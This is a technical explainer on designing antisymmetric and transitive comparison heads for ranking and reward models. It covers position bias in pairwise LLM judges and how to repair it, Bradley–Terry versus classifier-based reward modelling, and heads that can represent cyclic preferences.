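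The network can represent any complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of items. Köppel and colleagues show this by assigning scores one item at a time. A new item that ties with an earlier one receives the same score. One that beats all earlier items receives the highest score so far plus 1, one that loses to them all receives the lowest minus 1, and any other receives a score halfway between those of its two neighbours. A large enough encoder can then approximate these scores. The construction fails only when the preferences contain a cycle.

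### What the DirectRanker benchmarks measure

Köppel and colleagues tested DirectRanker on three public collections of search results. The scores below are NDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a ranking places relevant pages among its first ten results.

| | MSLR-WEB10K | MQ2007 | MQ2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRanker | 0.440 | 0.540 | 0.720 |
| RankNet | 0.157 | 0.525 | 0.716 |
| ListNet | 0.157 | 0.526 | 0.719 |
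| AdaRank | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.722 |
| LambdaMART | 0.476 | 0.531 | 0.723 |

On the two smaller collections, MQ2007 and MQ2008, the differences are too small to distinguish from noise. On MSLR-WEB10K, which has 10,000 queries, DirectRanker scored second to LambdaMART, a method based on decision trees, and far above RankNet.

Symmetry cannot explain DirectRanker's lead over RankNet, because RankNet has the same symmetry. Köppel and colleagues credit their looser constraints and a more modern optimiser, but the software may have mattered more. They wrote DirectRanker in TensorFlow and took the other four methods in the table from the RankLib library. ListNet, which trains on whole lists with a different loss, scored 0.157, the same as RankNet, which suggests the two RankLib programs share a problem. Köppel and colleagues also wrote a TensorFlow version of RankNet, but they report only its running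 time, which was similar to DirectRanker's.

RankNet's loss has done much better elsewhere. In *NeuralNDCG* (2021), networks trained with it scored between 0.508 and 0.527 on the larger collection from which MSLR-WEB10K comes, and the best method scored 0.535. The data and network architecture differ, so these figures are only a rough guide to what RankNet should have achieved on MSLR-WEB10K. *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026) describes a similar problem with LambdaMART, where many authors have claimed state-of-the-art results after comparing their methods with weaker implementations such as RankLib's.

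### Why a shared encoder is not enough

Most deep-learning software adds a bias to every layer by default. If *a* scores 0.2 more than *b*, and the head adds a bias of 0.5 after subtracting the second score from the first, the output is 0.7 when *a* comes first and 0.3 when *b* comes first. Both outputs are positive, so the model prefers whichever input comes first.

| Order | Score gap | Output with bias | Chance that the first item wins |
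|---|---|---|---|
| *a* first | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| *b* first | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.574 |

Whichever item is placed first wins, and the win probabilities of *a* and *b* add up to 1.242. If an item were compared with itself, the copy placed first would win with a probability of 0.622. The order also decides the winner for every other pair whose scores differ by less than 0.5. Pairs with a larger gap still get the right winner, so a test set of easy pairs would not reveal the problem.

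A bias inside each score cancels in the subtraction, but one added afterward does not, and it is especially harmful when the training data always list the winner first. Köppel and colleagues point out that an antisymmetric network can safely learn from such data, and Hallaç and Oğul relied on this when they stored each pair of essays once, with the better essay first. If the head added a bias after the subtraction, the gradient of the loss with respect to that bias would be −(1 − *p*) for every pair, where *p* is the probability given to the recorded winner, so every training step would raise the bias. The network could bring its loss close to zero by always choosing the first essay, without learning anything about essays.

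### DeepChess: a shared encoder with an ordinary head

*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) compares two chess positions using a shared encoder and a head that has no symmetry constraint. Its training data come from 640,000 computer chess games. David, Netanyahu and Wolf discarded the draws and took ten random positions from each remaining game, leaving out the first five moves and any position where the next move was a capture. This gave about 2.2 million positions from games that White won and 1.6 million from games that White lost. Each training pair contains one position of each kind, and the network is trained to identify which came from White's win. The labels come from game results rather than human judgments of the pairs.

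The network receives each position as 773 bits that record where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and who may still castle. David and colleagues first trained an encoder to compress and reconstruct two million positions, without using the game results. They then connected two copies of the encoder, with shared weights, to a head with layers of 400, 200, 100 and 2 units. The last two units give the probabilities that the first or the second position is better for White. They trained the whole network for 1,000 rounds of a million new pairs each, choosing the order within each pair at random.

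The head has separate weights for the two encodings, so it can learn to favor one side. The random order discourages this but doesn't rule it out. David and colleagues do not report how often swapping the positions reversed the verdict. Such a head can remain biased, as in *Event2Reward* (2026), where a robot reward model picked the successful attempt 92.6% of the time when it came first and 99.3% when it came second.

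DeepChess chose correctly for 98.0% of the validation pairs. This is surprisingly high, since many positions early in a game are nearly equal. One possible reason is that the network recognised games it had seen in training. David and colleagues describe setting aside positions, not whole games, so positions from one game could have ended up in both the training and validation sets.

The matches are stronger evidence. Chess programs look many moves ahead and normally use numerical scores to decide which lines of play to abandon. DeepChess produces no scores, so David and colleagues changed the search to store the best positions found so far and compare each new position with them. They used the network in Falcon, a grandmaster-level program, in place of an evaluation function that Falcon's developers had tuned by hand for nearly ten years.

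| Match of 100 games | DeepChess | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Against Falcon, equal time | 51.5 | 48.5 |
| Against Falcon, four times as much time for DeepChess | 63.5 | 36.5 |
| Against Crafty, equal time | 59.0 | 41.0 |

Even after David and colleagues compressed the network into a smaller one, its evaluation was four times slower than Falcon's own, and the extra time in one match compensated for this. An ordinary head can therefore work very well in practice. But the search discards a position once a better one appears, which makes sense only if the new position would also beat everything the old one had beaten, and the head doesn't guarantee this. If its comparisons contain cycles or depend on the order of the inputs, the chosen move can depend on the order in which the program examines the moves.

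A test on shopping data gives a rough idea of how much the constraint improves accuracy. In *A unified Neural Network Approach to E-Commerce Relevance Learning*, Jiang, Shang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on clicks from the Chinese retailer JD.com to predict which of two products suited a search better. A network that subtracted two scores ordered 64.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.7% for a pairwise network without the twin structure. Their data presented each pair in random order. The twin structure shares weights as well as subtracting scores, so the four-point difference reflects the combined effect of both. Jiang and colleagues chose this structure mainly because, after training, they could keep one half of the network and use it to score products individually.

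### Making any comparison antisymmetric

Subtracting two scores rules out cyclic preferences but also prevents the head from processing the two items jointly. A more flexible design can enforce only antisymmetry, either by constraining the weights or by running the comparison in both orders.

*SortNet* (Rigutini, Papini and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison reverse by constraining the network's weights. The network takes the features of both items as one input and has two outputs, one for "the first item is better" and one for "the second item is better". Each hidden neuron has a twin that applies the same weights with the two items swapped. A neuron's weight to each output equals its twin's weight to the other output. Twins have equal biases, as do the two outputs.

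Suppose each item has a single feature. A hidden neuron multiplies the first item's feature by 3 and the second's by 1, so its twin uses 1 and 3. For items with the values 2 and 1, the neuron receives 7 and the twin 5. When the items are swapped, the neuron receives 5 and the twin 7. Because the twins' connections to the outputs are crossed, the two outputs exchange values as well. The difference between the outputs is therefore antisymmetric, even though each hidden neuron takes both items as input.

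Rigutini and colleagues prove that, even with these constraints, SortNet can approximate every function with the required symmetry that ordinary networks with one hidden layer can approximate. Their construction starts with an ordinary network that approximates half the target function to within *ε*/2, then adds a twin for each hidden neuron, which doubles the number of hidden neurons. The original neurons supply one half of the target and the twins supply the other, so the total error is at most *ε*.

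SortNet can represent comparison functions with cycles, so sorting a list with it may give different results for different starting orders. Rigutini and colleagues checked this by shuffling the items and changing the sorting algorithm. The results were usually identical, and the rare differences affected only 1 to 5 positions in 1,000. On the TD2004 search benchmark, SortNet reached an NDCG@10 of 0.51, against 0.47 for the best other method. On TD2003, it reached at most 0.31, against 0.37 for the best method.

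The alternative works with any network *g* that takes two items and gives a number. Run it in both orders and subtract:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*, *b*) − *g*(*b*, *a*)

Swapping *a* and *b* exchanges the two terms, which reverses the sign. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses this formula to learn the best order for a set of items, and Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell use it to rank players. The subtraction removes only the part of *g* that stays the same when the items are swapped. If *g* is already antisymmetric, the subtraction doubles it, and halving the result restores it. In the biased head example, *g* gives 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so half the difference is 0.2, the true score gap.

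The same repair is possible with probabilities. When a language model judges two answers, *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) restores the symmetry by averaging the two orders:

½(*J*(*a*, *b*) + 1 − *J*(*b*, *a*))

Here *J*(*a*, *b*) is the judge's probability that *a* is better when *a* comes first. For the biased head, the average is 0.547, close to the 0.550 that corresponds to a gap of 0.2. But with a bias of 5 instead of 0.5, *J*(*a*, *b*) is 0.9945 and *J*(*b*, *a*) is 0.9918, so the average is 0.501. The preference almost disappears, whereas subtracting before the sigmoid would still give 0.550. If the judge returns only a winner and picks the first answer both times, the average is exactly one half. Averaging therefore makes a strongly biased judge consistent, but it doesn't recover any preference that the bias may have hidden.

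The averaging also works for heads with more than two outcomes. Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, train a network to compare encoded numbers, with outputs for "smaller", "larger" and "equal". They run it in both orders, exchange "smaller" and "larger" in the reversed run, and average the two results. They prove that the averaged comparison can never rank a number below itself, or rank each of two numbers below the other. The network must still learn from the data to be transitive and to choose "smaller" or "larger" for any two different numbers.

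Running the comparison in both orders adds little compute if the network encodes each item separately, since only the head needs to run twice. A language model that takes both answers in one prompt must process the whole prompt again, which roughly doubles the compute.

Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell also show that a head can be more flexible than subtraction and remain transitive. Each player has one strength, but the chance of winning can be a general function of the two strengths, not just of their difference. In one version of their method, *f* must be antisymmetric and increase with the first player's strength. If *x* is stronger than *y*, then *f*(*x*, *y*) is greater than *f*(*y*, *y*), which is 0, so the stronger player is always the favourite and no cycle can occur. The learned functions looked similar across four animal-dominance data sets and different from those for human games.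 For men's tennis, the method's predictions were good enough to overcome a bookmaker's profit margin.

No head based on a single score can represent cycles, so the choice of head depends partly on whether the preferences contain real ones. In the table, "no" means the design does not guarantee the property, though a trained network may come close to it.

| Comparison head | Antisymmetric? | Transitive? | One score per item? |
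|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of scores, with an odd, sign-preserving output (Tesauro, RankNet, DirectRanker) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antisymmetric function of two scores that rises with the first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference of scores plus a bias | No | No | Yes |
| Difference of encodings, then several odd layers without biases | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary layers on both encodings (DeepChess) | No | No | No |
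| Twinned hidden neurons (SortNet) | Yes | No | No |
| *g*(*a*, *b*) − *g*(*b*, *a*), for any *g* | Yes | No | No |

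## What happens when the network must learn the symmetry from data

A comparison head that doesn't guarantee antisymmetry may still learn it from data. Whether it does depends largely on how the two items in each pair are ordered in the training set.

### When the winner always comes first

Preference data sets often have one column for the preferred item and another for the rejected one, so a program that reads the columns in order puts the winner first in every pair. A head that adds a bias *k* after subtracting the scores can then lower its loss just by raising *k*. The table shows the effect when the encoder gives every item the same score, so that the output is *k* alone.

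| Bias *k* | Probability that the first item wins | Loss | Gradient factor 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The factor in the last column scales the gradients of both the encoder and the bias. By the time *k* reaches 5, each pair changes the encoder about 75 times less than at the start, so the encoder has almost stopped learning. It may learn some real differences in quality before then, but the bias tends to grow faster because every pair pushes it in the same direction, while different pairs often push the encoder's weights in opposite directions.

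An ordinary evaluation may not reveal the problem. If the test set also lists winners first, a network that always answers "first" scores 100%, but swapping the two columns drops its score to 0%.

An antisymmetric network can't fail this way, because no choice of weights makes the first item win regardless of what the items are. The standard method, which subtracts the loser's score from the winner's, is antisymmetric, so it can safely train on data that always lists the winner first.

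### Training on both orders

Swap augmentation means training on every pair in both orders, with the label reversed in the second. Let *g* be the winner's score minus the loser's. The biased head gives *g* + *k* when the winner comes first and −*g* + *k* when the loser does. Adding the two losses and taking the slope with respect to *k* gives:

slope = sigmoid(*g* + *k*) + sigmoid(−*g* + *k*) − 1

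The two sigmoids are the win probabilities that the model gives to the first item in each order, so the slope is their sum minus 1. In the earlier example, with a score gap of 0.2 and a bias of 0.5, it is 0.668 + 0.574 − 1 = 0.242. When *k* is positive, the slope is positive and training lowers *k*. When *k* is negative, the slope is negative and training raises it. At *k* = 0 the slope is zero, whatever the score gap. So each pair on its own moves the bias towards zero, whereas with winner-first data every pair raises it.

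A similar argument covers heads of any design. Write the loss for an output *z* in favour of the winner as *ℓ*(*z*) = log(1 + e^(−*z*)). This curve bends upwards everywhere, so the average loss at two points is never below the loss at their midpoint:

½*ℓ*(*f*(*a*, *b*)) + ½*ℓ*(−*f*(*b*, *a*)) ≥ *ℓ*(½(*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*b*, *a*)))

The left side, 0.629 in the example, is the augmented loss when *a* is the winner. The right side, 0.598, is the loss of the antisymmetric comparison that comes from running *f* in both orders and halving the difference. The best possible fit to augmented data is therefore antisymmetric on the training pairs. However, training may not find that fit, and the network may still treat new pairs inconsistently.

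Swap augmentation adds nothing to a network that is already antisymmetric. Such a network gives the correct outcome the same probability in both orders, so the swapped copy of a pair has the same loss and gradient as the original. Training on both copies doubles the computation without changing the average gradient.

### Comparing the repairs

The repair that needs the least computation is to show each pair once, with its two items in random order, as David and colleagues did for DeepChess. On average this gives the same gradient as swap augmentation, but it only approximately balances how often the winner comes first. With 10,000 pairs, the share of winners in first place typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point. With 100 pairs on an unusual topic, the typical difference is 5 points, and a flexible head could learn a position bias for that topic. Drawing a new random order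 on each pass through the data reduces this risk.

A more direct approach is to penalise inconsistent verdicts. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, describe a reward model from ByteDance that works this way. It is a language model that reads a question and two answers and replies "yes" or "no" to whether one answer is better than the other. Language models often start out with a strong position bias, so the researchers put both orders of every pair in the same batch and added a penalty to the usual loss. If *J*(*a*, *b*) is the model's probability that *a* is better when *a* comes first, the penalty is:

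(*J*(*a*, *b*) + *J*(*b*, *a*) − 1)²

For the biased head in the example, the penalty is 0.242², or about 0.059. Xu, Zuo and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.1, which gives about 0.006, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.629. They kept the weight small to preserve some difference between the two positions. The penalty can't replace the ordinary loss, because a model that gives every pair a probability of one half has a penalty of zero.

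The training set contained 261,760 human comparisons. On test pairs similar to the training data, the model's accuracy was 68.3% in one order and 68.4% in the other. On prompts from a different source, it was 74.4% and 70.5%, so a gap of 3.9 points remained despite the augmentation and the penalty. Because training combined the two, the results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

Averaging over both orders whenever the model was used removed the remaining inconsistency, so two identical answers always get a probability of exactly one half. It also raised accuracy to 69.5% on the similar pairs. On the other source, accuracy was 74.4%, the same as with the better of the two orders.

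A fifth option is to discard pairs whose winner changes when the order of the answers is swapped. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judge, Rubric-ARM, writes a list of criteria for a prompt and then compares two answers against it. When they used its verdicts to train another language model, they kept only the pairs with the same winner in both orders. This removes verdicts that depend on position, but it probably also removes many close pairs, which may be the most informative.

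| Repair | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | The pull on the bias averages out over many pairs |
| Swap augmentation | Twice the training computation per pair | The best possible fit to the training pairs is antisymmetric |
| Penalty on inconsistent verdicts | Both orders in each batch, and a weight to tune | None, though inconsistency should shrink |
| Averaging both orders in use | Twice the computation for every comparison | Exact antisymmetry, but not a correct verdict |
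| Discarding conflicting pairs | Twice the computation, and fewer pairs | The same winner in both orders for every pair that remains |

Training a judge to give consistent verdicts may also help. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges without human labels by rewarding verdicts that matched a label built from the judge's own current and earlier verdicts. They report that this reduced position bias. On JudgeBench, where they counted a pair only if the judge was right in both orders, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.1% for a small model and from 54.3% to 56.9% for a larger one. Ordinary fine-tuning on human labels lowered the scores to 43.7% and 51.7%. However, a judge can repeat its verdicts perfectly and still be inconsistent across orders, for example by always choosing the first answer. The JudgeBench score also combines accuracy with consistency, so some of the gain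 may come from better judgement alone.

### Measured position bias

The measurements below come from models that read both items in one input, not from Siamese networks. A Siamese network scores each item separately and subtracts the scores, so it has no position bias to measure.

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested several judges on the same pairs in fixed, reverse and random order. Order had the largest effect on RRM-7B, a judge that reasons in writing before it answers. On PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of how well answers follow instructions, its accuracy was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. In random order it was 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Testing only the favourable order would have made RRM-7B look like a fairly good judge of these answers.

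Averaged over six benchmarks, the gap between RRM-7B's highest and lowest accuracy across the three settings was 22.08 points. For Rubric-ARM, which trained on pairs in random order, the gap was 1.27 points. Xu, Liu and colleagues credit the random order for much of this stability. But an earlier judge of the same type, trained without reinforcement learning, varied by only 2.47 points, so other parts of the design probably matter too.

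A judge can also have a large position bias even if its accuracy barely changes when the answers are swapped. Suppose the better answer comes first in half the pairs in a test set. A judge that always picks the first answer is right 50% of the time, and reversing every pair leaves its accuracy at 50%, even though it now picks the other answer in every pair. Comparing its two verdicts on each pair reveals the bias.

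*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) tests judges on 250 pairs, each with a correct mathematical proof in the programming language Lean and an incorrect attempt at the same theorem. It measures accuracy with the correct proof first, with the correct proof second, and when a pair counts only if the judge is right in both orders.

| Judge | Correct proof first | Correct proof second | Right both times |
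|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 39.7% |
| LMUnit-72B | 66.4% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2% | 58.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in writing proofs, chose the first proof almost every time. Most models also favoured the first proof, though Selene and RISE-Judge favoured the second. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model in the test, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 64.9% of pairs.

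Position may not explain all of these reversals. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the last column is close to the product of the first two (59.2% and 40.8%, respectively), as one would expect if a model's verdicts in the two orders were independent. Ulusan and colleagues ran the models with a setting that makes answers partly random, so some verdicts might have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

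The size of the bias also depends on the test material. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained two judges to compare the visual quality of videos, and counted the pairs whose verdict changed when they swapped the videos. On their own benchmark, the verdict changed for 16.42% of pairs with the basic version, 21.12% with a version that explains its reasoning first, and 29.89% with UniRM, a general-purpose judge. On another benchmark, the rate was between 10.4% and 10.8% for all three judges, so the specialised judges no longer had an advantage. Writing out the reasoning did not reduce the bias on either benchmark.

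### What position bias does to a reward

A biased verdict does more damage when it is used for training. Chang, Cheng and colleagues measured this in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (November 2026), using the image generator SD3.5-Medium. For each prompt, the generator made eight images, and the judge Qwen3-VL-8B compared all 28 pairs. Each image's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, and training made the generator more likely to produce images like those with above-average rewards.

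The one-order version of this reward showed the earlier image in each pair first, and the judge picked that image 62.5% of the time. The first image in a group was shown first in all seven of its comparisons and earned an average reward of 0.625, while the last image earned 0.376. The eight images were samples from the same generator, so this difference had nothing to do with quality. A random order would have removed the early images' advantage, but the bias would still have added noise to each comparison.

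Chang and colleagues compared this with two rewards that used both orders. One counted votes and treated a pair as a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. The other summed the judge's log-odds (its outputs before the sigmoid) for each image, so that any constant preference for the first position cancelled. They measured the results with HPSv2.1, a separate model of human preferences.

| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | Win rate after training | Gain from choosing the best of eight |
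|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Both orders, counting votes | 56 | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Both orders, adding log-odds | 56 | 66.4% | 64.2% |

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained generator's image scored higher than the original generator's. The last column shows each method's improvement over a random pick when choosing one of eight images, as a share of the largest possible improvement. The one-order reward trailed the log-odds version by 3.8 points in training and by more than 16 points in selection. Part of the selection gap may come from an extra rule for resolving cycles, which the log-odds method used only for selection.

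With additional training runs, the estimated difference in training was 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 6.4). Human raters also preferred images from the generator trained with the log-odds reward, but only in 54.6% of judgements, so the effect on training seems real but modest.

Counting votes in both orders helped little in training, because it discards most of the information in the judge's output. When the judge compared the images that people had ranked highest for a prompt, its two verdicts conflicted on 45% of pairs, and voting recorded all of these as ties. Adding the log-odds from the two orders still gives a winner, because the judge may favour the image shown first strongly in one order and only weakly in the other. Using both orders doubles the number of comparisons, but the log-odds reward still did better than the one-order version when Chang and colleagues gave both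 the same total computing time.

### The case against training on pairs

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether training needs to enforce antisymmetry at all. Someone who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers needs only the right order, not accurate win probabilities. If *q* is the true quality, the learned score *r* is good enough when every two items of different quality satisfy:

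(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))(*q*(*a*) − *q*(*b*)) > 0

True quality is unobservable, so the training goal is order consistency, the probability that the model's ordering of a pair agrees with the annotator's label. The Bradley–Terry model is trained toward this goal with a loss on the difference between two scores. An alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on individual items instead of pairs, labeling each winner 1 and each loser 0. The classifier's output before the sigmoid then serves as the score.

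A union bound justifies this approach. If the classifier labels both items of a pair correctly, it puts them in the right order. The chance of mislabeling at least one item is at most the sum of the chances of mislabeling each. Reducing errors on single items therefore lowers the upper bound on ordering errors.

The classifier can classify both items of a pair as winners, which the Bradley–Terry loss rules out. But its comparisons still reverse exactly when the items are swapped, because each comparison subtracts two scores that the same model computed separately. The argument is therefore against building antisymmetry into the loss, and does not support a comparison head that depends on order.

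The method has a disadvantage in principle, because a good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a bad answer that lost to a mediocre one. The classifier must learn to ignore whatever the two answers in a pair have in common, whereas paired training cancels it by subtracting one score from the other.

#### The error bound

Sun, Shen and Ton also prove a bound that links agreement with the labels to agreement with true quality. They assume that annotators are more likely to label a pair correctly when the true difference in quality is larger. The bound has two conditions:

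1. The model disagrees with at most a share *δε* of the labels, where *ε* is below 0.15 and *δ* is between 0 and 1.
2. On all but a share *κ* of pairs, annotators are right with a probability of at least √(1 − 3*ε* + *ε*²) + *ε*.

The model then orders at least this share of pairs correctly:

1 − 4*ε* − *κ* − *δ*

With *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.2, the model may disagree with at most 1% of the labels, and annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time. The guarantee is then 60% minus *κ*. If the model disagrees with a share *s* of the labels, the best choice of *ε* and *δ* gives a guarantee of 1 − 4√*s* − *κ*, which can exceed 50% only if *s* is below about 1.6%. On new pairs, no model can be expected to agree with noisy labels more often than the labels agree with the truth. The labels in the experiments were wrong between 5% and 38% of the time, so the bound can't explain the results.

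#### The experiments

The comparison covered more than 12,000 runs, using six language models' answers to prompts from two public data sets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model served as the annotator, and the researchers added errors to its labels, more often when the two answers were similar in quality. They trained three reward models on numerical representations of the answers: a Siamese network with the Bradley–Terry loss, a classifier with the same type of network, and a classifier based on decision trees. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the annotator scored that answer.

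The classifiers outperformed the Bradley–Terry network overall, and at every amount of data that Sun and colleagues tested at a fixed level of noise, from 5,000 to 40,000 labelled pairs. The Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its results fell faster as errors increased.

The simulated annotators chose correctly with a probability equal to the sigmoid of a constant times the difference in quality, which is the Bradley–Terry model with rescaled scores. The Bradley–Terry network's assumption about how annotators choose was therefore correct, so it can't explain why the network performed worse.

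Real labels may well be noisy enough to favour the classifier. In the experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68.0% of their choices after three days. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, about 20% of the labels would be wrong. But annotators also make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, and the experiments on the classifier did not include human annotators.

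### Two tests for any comparison model

The swap test runs unlabeled pairs through the model in both orders and measures how often the same position wins both times. An antisymmetric model scores 0%, apart from exact ties, and a model that always picks the first item scores 100%. Counting these wins separately for the first and second positions shows the direction of the bias. If the model gives probabilities, the average of *J*(*a*, *b*) + *J*(*b*, *a*) − 1 shows both the direction and size of the bias.

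The test should include close pairs, since a moderate bias doesn't change the verdict on easy ones. If the model's answers are partly random, running the same order twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.

A model can pass the swap test and still be useless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same result in both orders on 98.4% of the FormalRewardBench pairs, but was never right in both orders. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that it consistently chose the wrong proof. If so, reversing its verdicts would make it right in both orders on 98.4% of the pairs, so it seems more likely that it often failed to give a usable answer.

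The identical-items test, which is even simpler, puts the same item in both places and checks that the output is 0, or that the win probability is one half. If the head subtracts the scores and adds a bias, the output is the bias, so a win probability of 0.622 means a bias of 0.5.

An antisymmetric model must pass this test, but other models can pass it too. For example, a head that returned (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))² would give 0 for identical items and a positive number for any two items with different scores, so whichever item came first would win. Only the swap test would detect this bias toward the first item.

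Both tests should use the model's raw output, because averaging over the two orders makes any model pass. A Siamese network that subtracts scores should also pass both, up to rounding errors. If it fails, the program probably has a bug, such as a leftover bias in the head. Another common cause is leaving dropout on during testing. This training technique randomly switches off parts of the network, so the same item can get two different scores.

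## When one score per item is not enough

Antisymmetry applies to each pair of items separately, whereas transitivity relates several pairs. A head that subtracts two scores has both properties, so it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. In rock, paper, scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. These preferences are antisymmetric because swapping the two items in a pair doesn't change which one wins. But scores that matched them would have to satisfy *r*(paper) > *r*(rock), *r*(scissors) > *r*(paper) and *r*(rock) > *r*(scissors), which together imply the contradiction *r*(rock) > *r*(rock).

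Training a Bradley–Terry model on these results still produces scores. Suppose each of the three results appears equally often in the data. The three gaps between winner and loser always add up to zero:

(*r*(paper) − *r*(rock)) + (*r*(scissors) − *r*(paper)) + (*r*(rock) − *r*(scissors)) = 0

Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss is lowest when the three gaps are equal. The gaps add up to zero, so at that point each gap must be zero. The best fit therefore gives every pair a probability of 50%, with an average loss of 0.693. Raising paper's score by one point would lower the loss on paper against rock to 0.313, but raise the loss on scissors against paper to 1.313 and the average to 0.773.

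More data of the same kind would not change this. The fitted model gives the three items equal scores, as it would for three equally good items, so its output cannot distinguish a cycle from a set of ties. If training leaves small differences between the scores, the model gets one or two of the three pairs right, depending on the order of the scores, but no set of scores can get all three right.

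### Antisymmetric heads that allow cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a list of numbers and the subtraction with a product. In the smallest version of their general preference model, each item has two numbers, and the comparison is:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁

Swapping the items exchanges the two products, which flips the sign. The difference equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from *a* to *b*. So *a* beats *b* whenever *b* lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from *a*, and three items spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle.

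| Item | Encoding | Beats | *f* | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | (1, 0) | Scissors | 0.866 | 70% |
| Scissors | (−0.5, 0.866) | Paper | 0.866 | 70% |
| Paper | (−0.5, −0.866) | Rock | 0.866 | 70% |

Doubling the length of every vector multiplies *f* by four and raises the probabilities to 97%. Zhang and colleagues instead fix each vector's length at 1 and have the network compute the strength of the preference from the prompt.

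For longer encodings, the model applies the formula to each successive pair of numbers and adds the results. In matrix form this is *f*(*a*, *b*) = *h*(*a*)ᵀ*W* *h*(*b*), where *h* is the encoder and *W* is skew-symmetric, meaning that *W*ᵀ = −*W*. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2*n* numbers per item are enough to reproduce any antisymmetric table of preferences among *n* items. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case, since the encoding (*r*(*a*), 1) gives *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). The idea predates reward models, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work that generalised standard utility theory to allow cycles.

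Two numbers per item are not always enough. Suppose the game gains a fourth item, dynamite, that beats the other three. They would all have to lie within the half-turn anticlockwise from dynamite, but items within one half-turn have a consistent order and cannot form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that four numbers can represent a cycle together with an item that beats all its members. They also prove that, for encodings of any fixed length, some cycles leave no room for such an item. Their solution is to add the two kinds of head together:

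*f*(*a*, *b*) = *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) + *h*(*a*)ᵀ*W* *h*(*b*)

With two-number encodings of length 1, the last term stays between −1 and 1. If dynamite has a score of 3 and the others have a score of 0, dynamite has at least an 88% chance of beating each of them, and the cycle among the others stays intact.

CmpNN, the comparator inside SortNet, allows cycles by a different route, through its twinned hidden neurons. In the notation of Damke and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks*, the two groups of hidden neurons are:

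*z*₁ = *τ*(*W*₁*a* + *W*₂*b* + *c*) and *z*₂ = *τ*(*W*₂*a* + *W*₁*b* + *c*)

Here *τ* is the activation function and *c* a shared bias. The network then computes a vote for each item, with a second shared bias *c*′:

vote for *a* = *τ*(*w*₁·*z*₁ + *w*₂·*z*₂ + *c*′)

vote for *b* = *τ*(*w*₂·*z*₁ + *w*₁·*z*₂ + *c*′)

The item with the larger vote wins. If *W*₁ and *w*₁ are zero, the vote for *a* depends only on *a* and the vote for *b* only on *b*, so the network just compares two scores. Other weights allow cycles. For rock, paper, scissors, three hidden neurons and their twins are enough. One neuron responds only when the first item is paper and the second is rock, and the other two each respond only to one of the remaining winning pairs.

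### Do these heads predict preferences better?

Zhang and colleagues built artificial preference cycles from a data set that rates each answer separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On four sets of cycles, their model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The test pairs came from the same data set as the training pairs, so this result mainly confirms that the head can represent cycles.

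On ordinary preference data the advantage is smaller and less consistent. On RewardBench, the general preference model raised the average score from 74.85% to 82.29% with a small language model as the encoder, but only from 90.56% to 91.90% with a larger one. Huang, Li and colleagues tested the models on a newer version, RewardBench 2. With the larger encoder, the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10%, the general preference model 70.08% and the hybrid 70.95%. When they removed the limit on vector length from a second version of the hybrid, its score rose by 0.58 points, so the hybrid's 0.85-point lead over Bradley–Terry could easily come from an incidental design choice.

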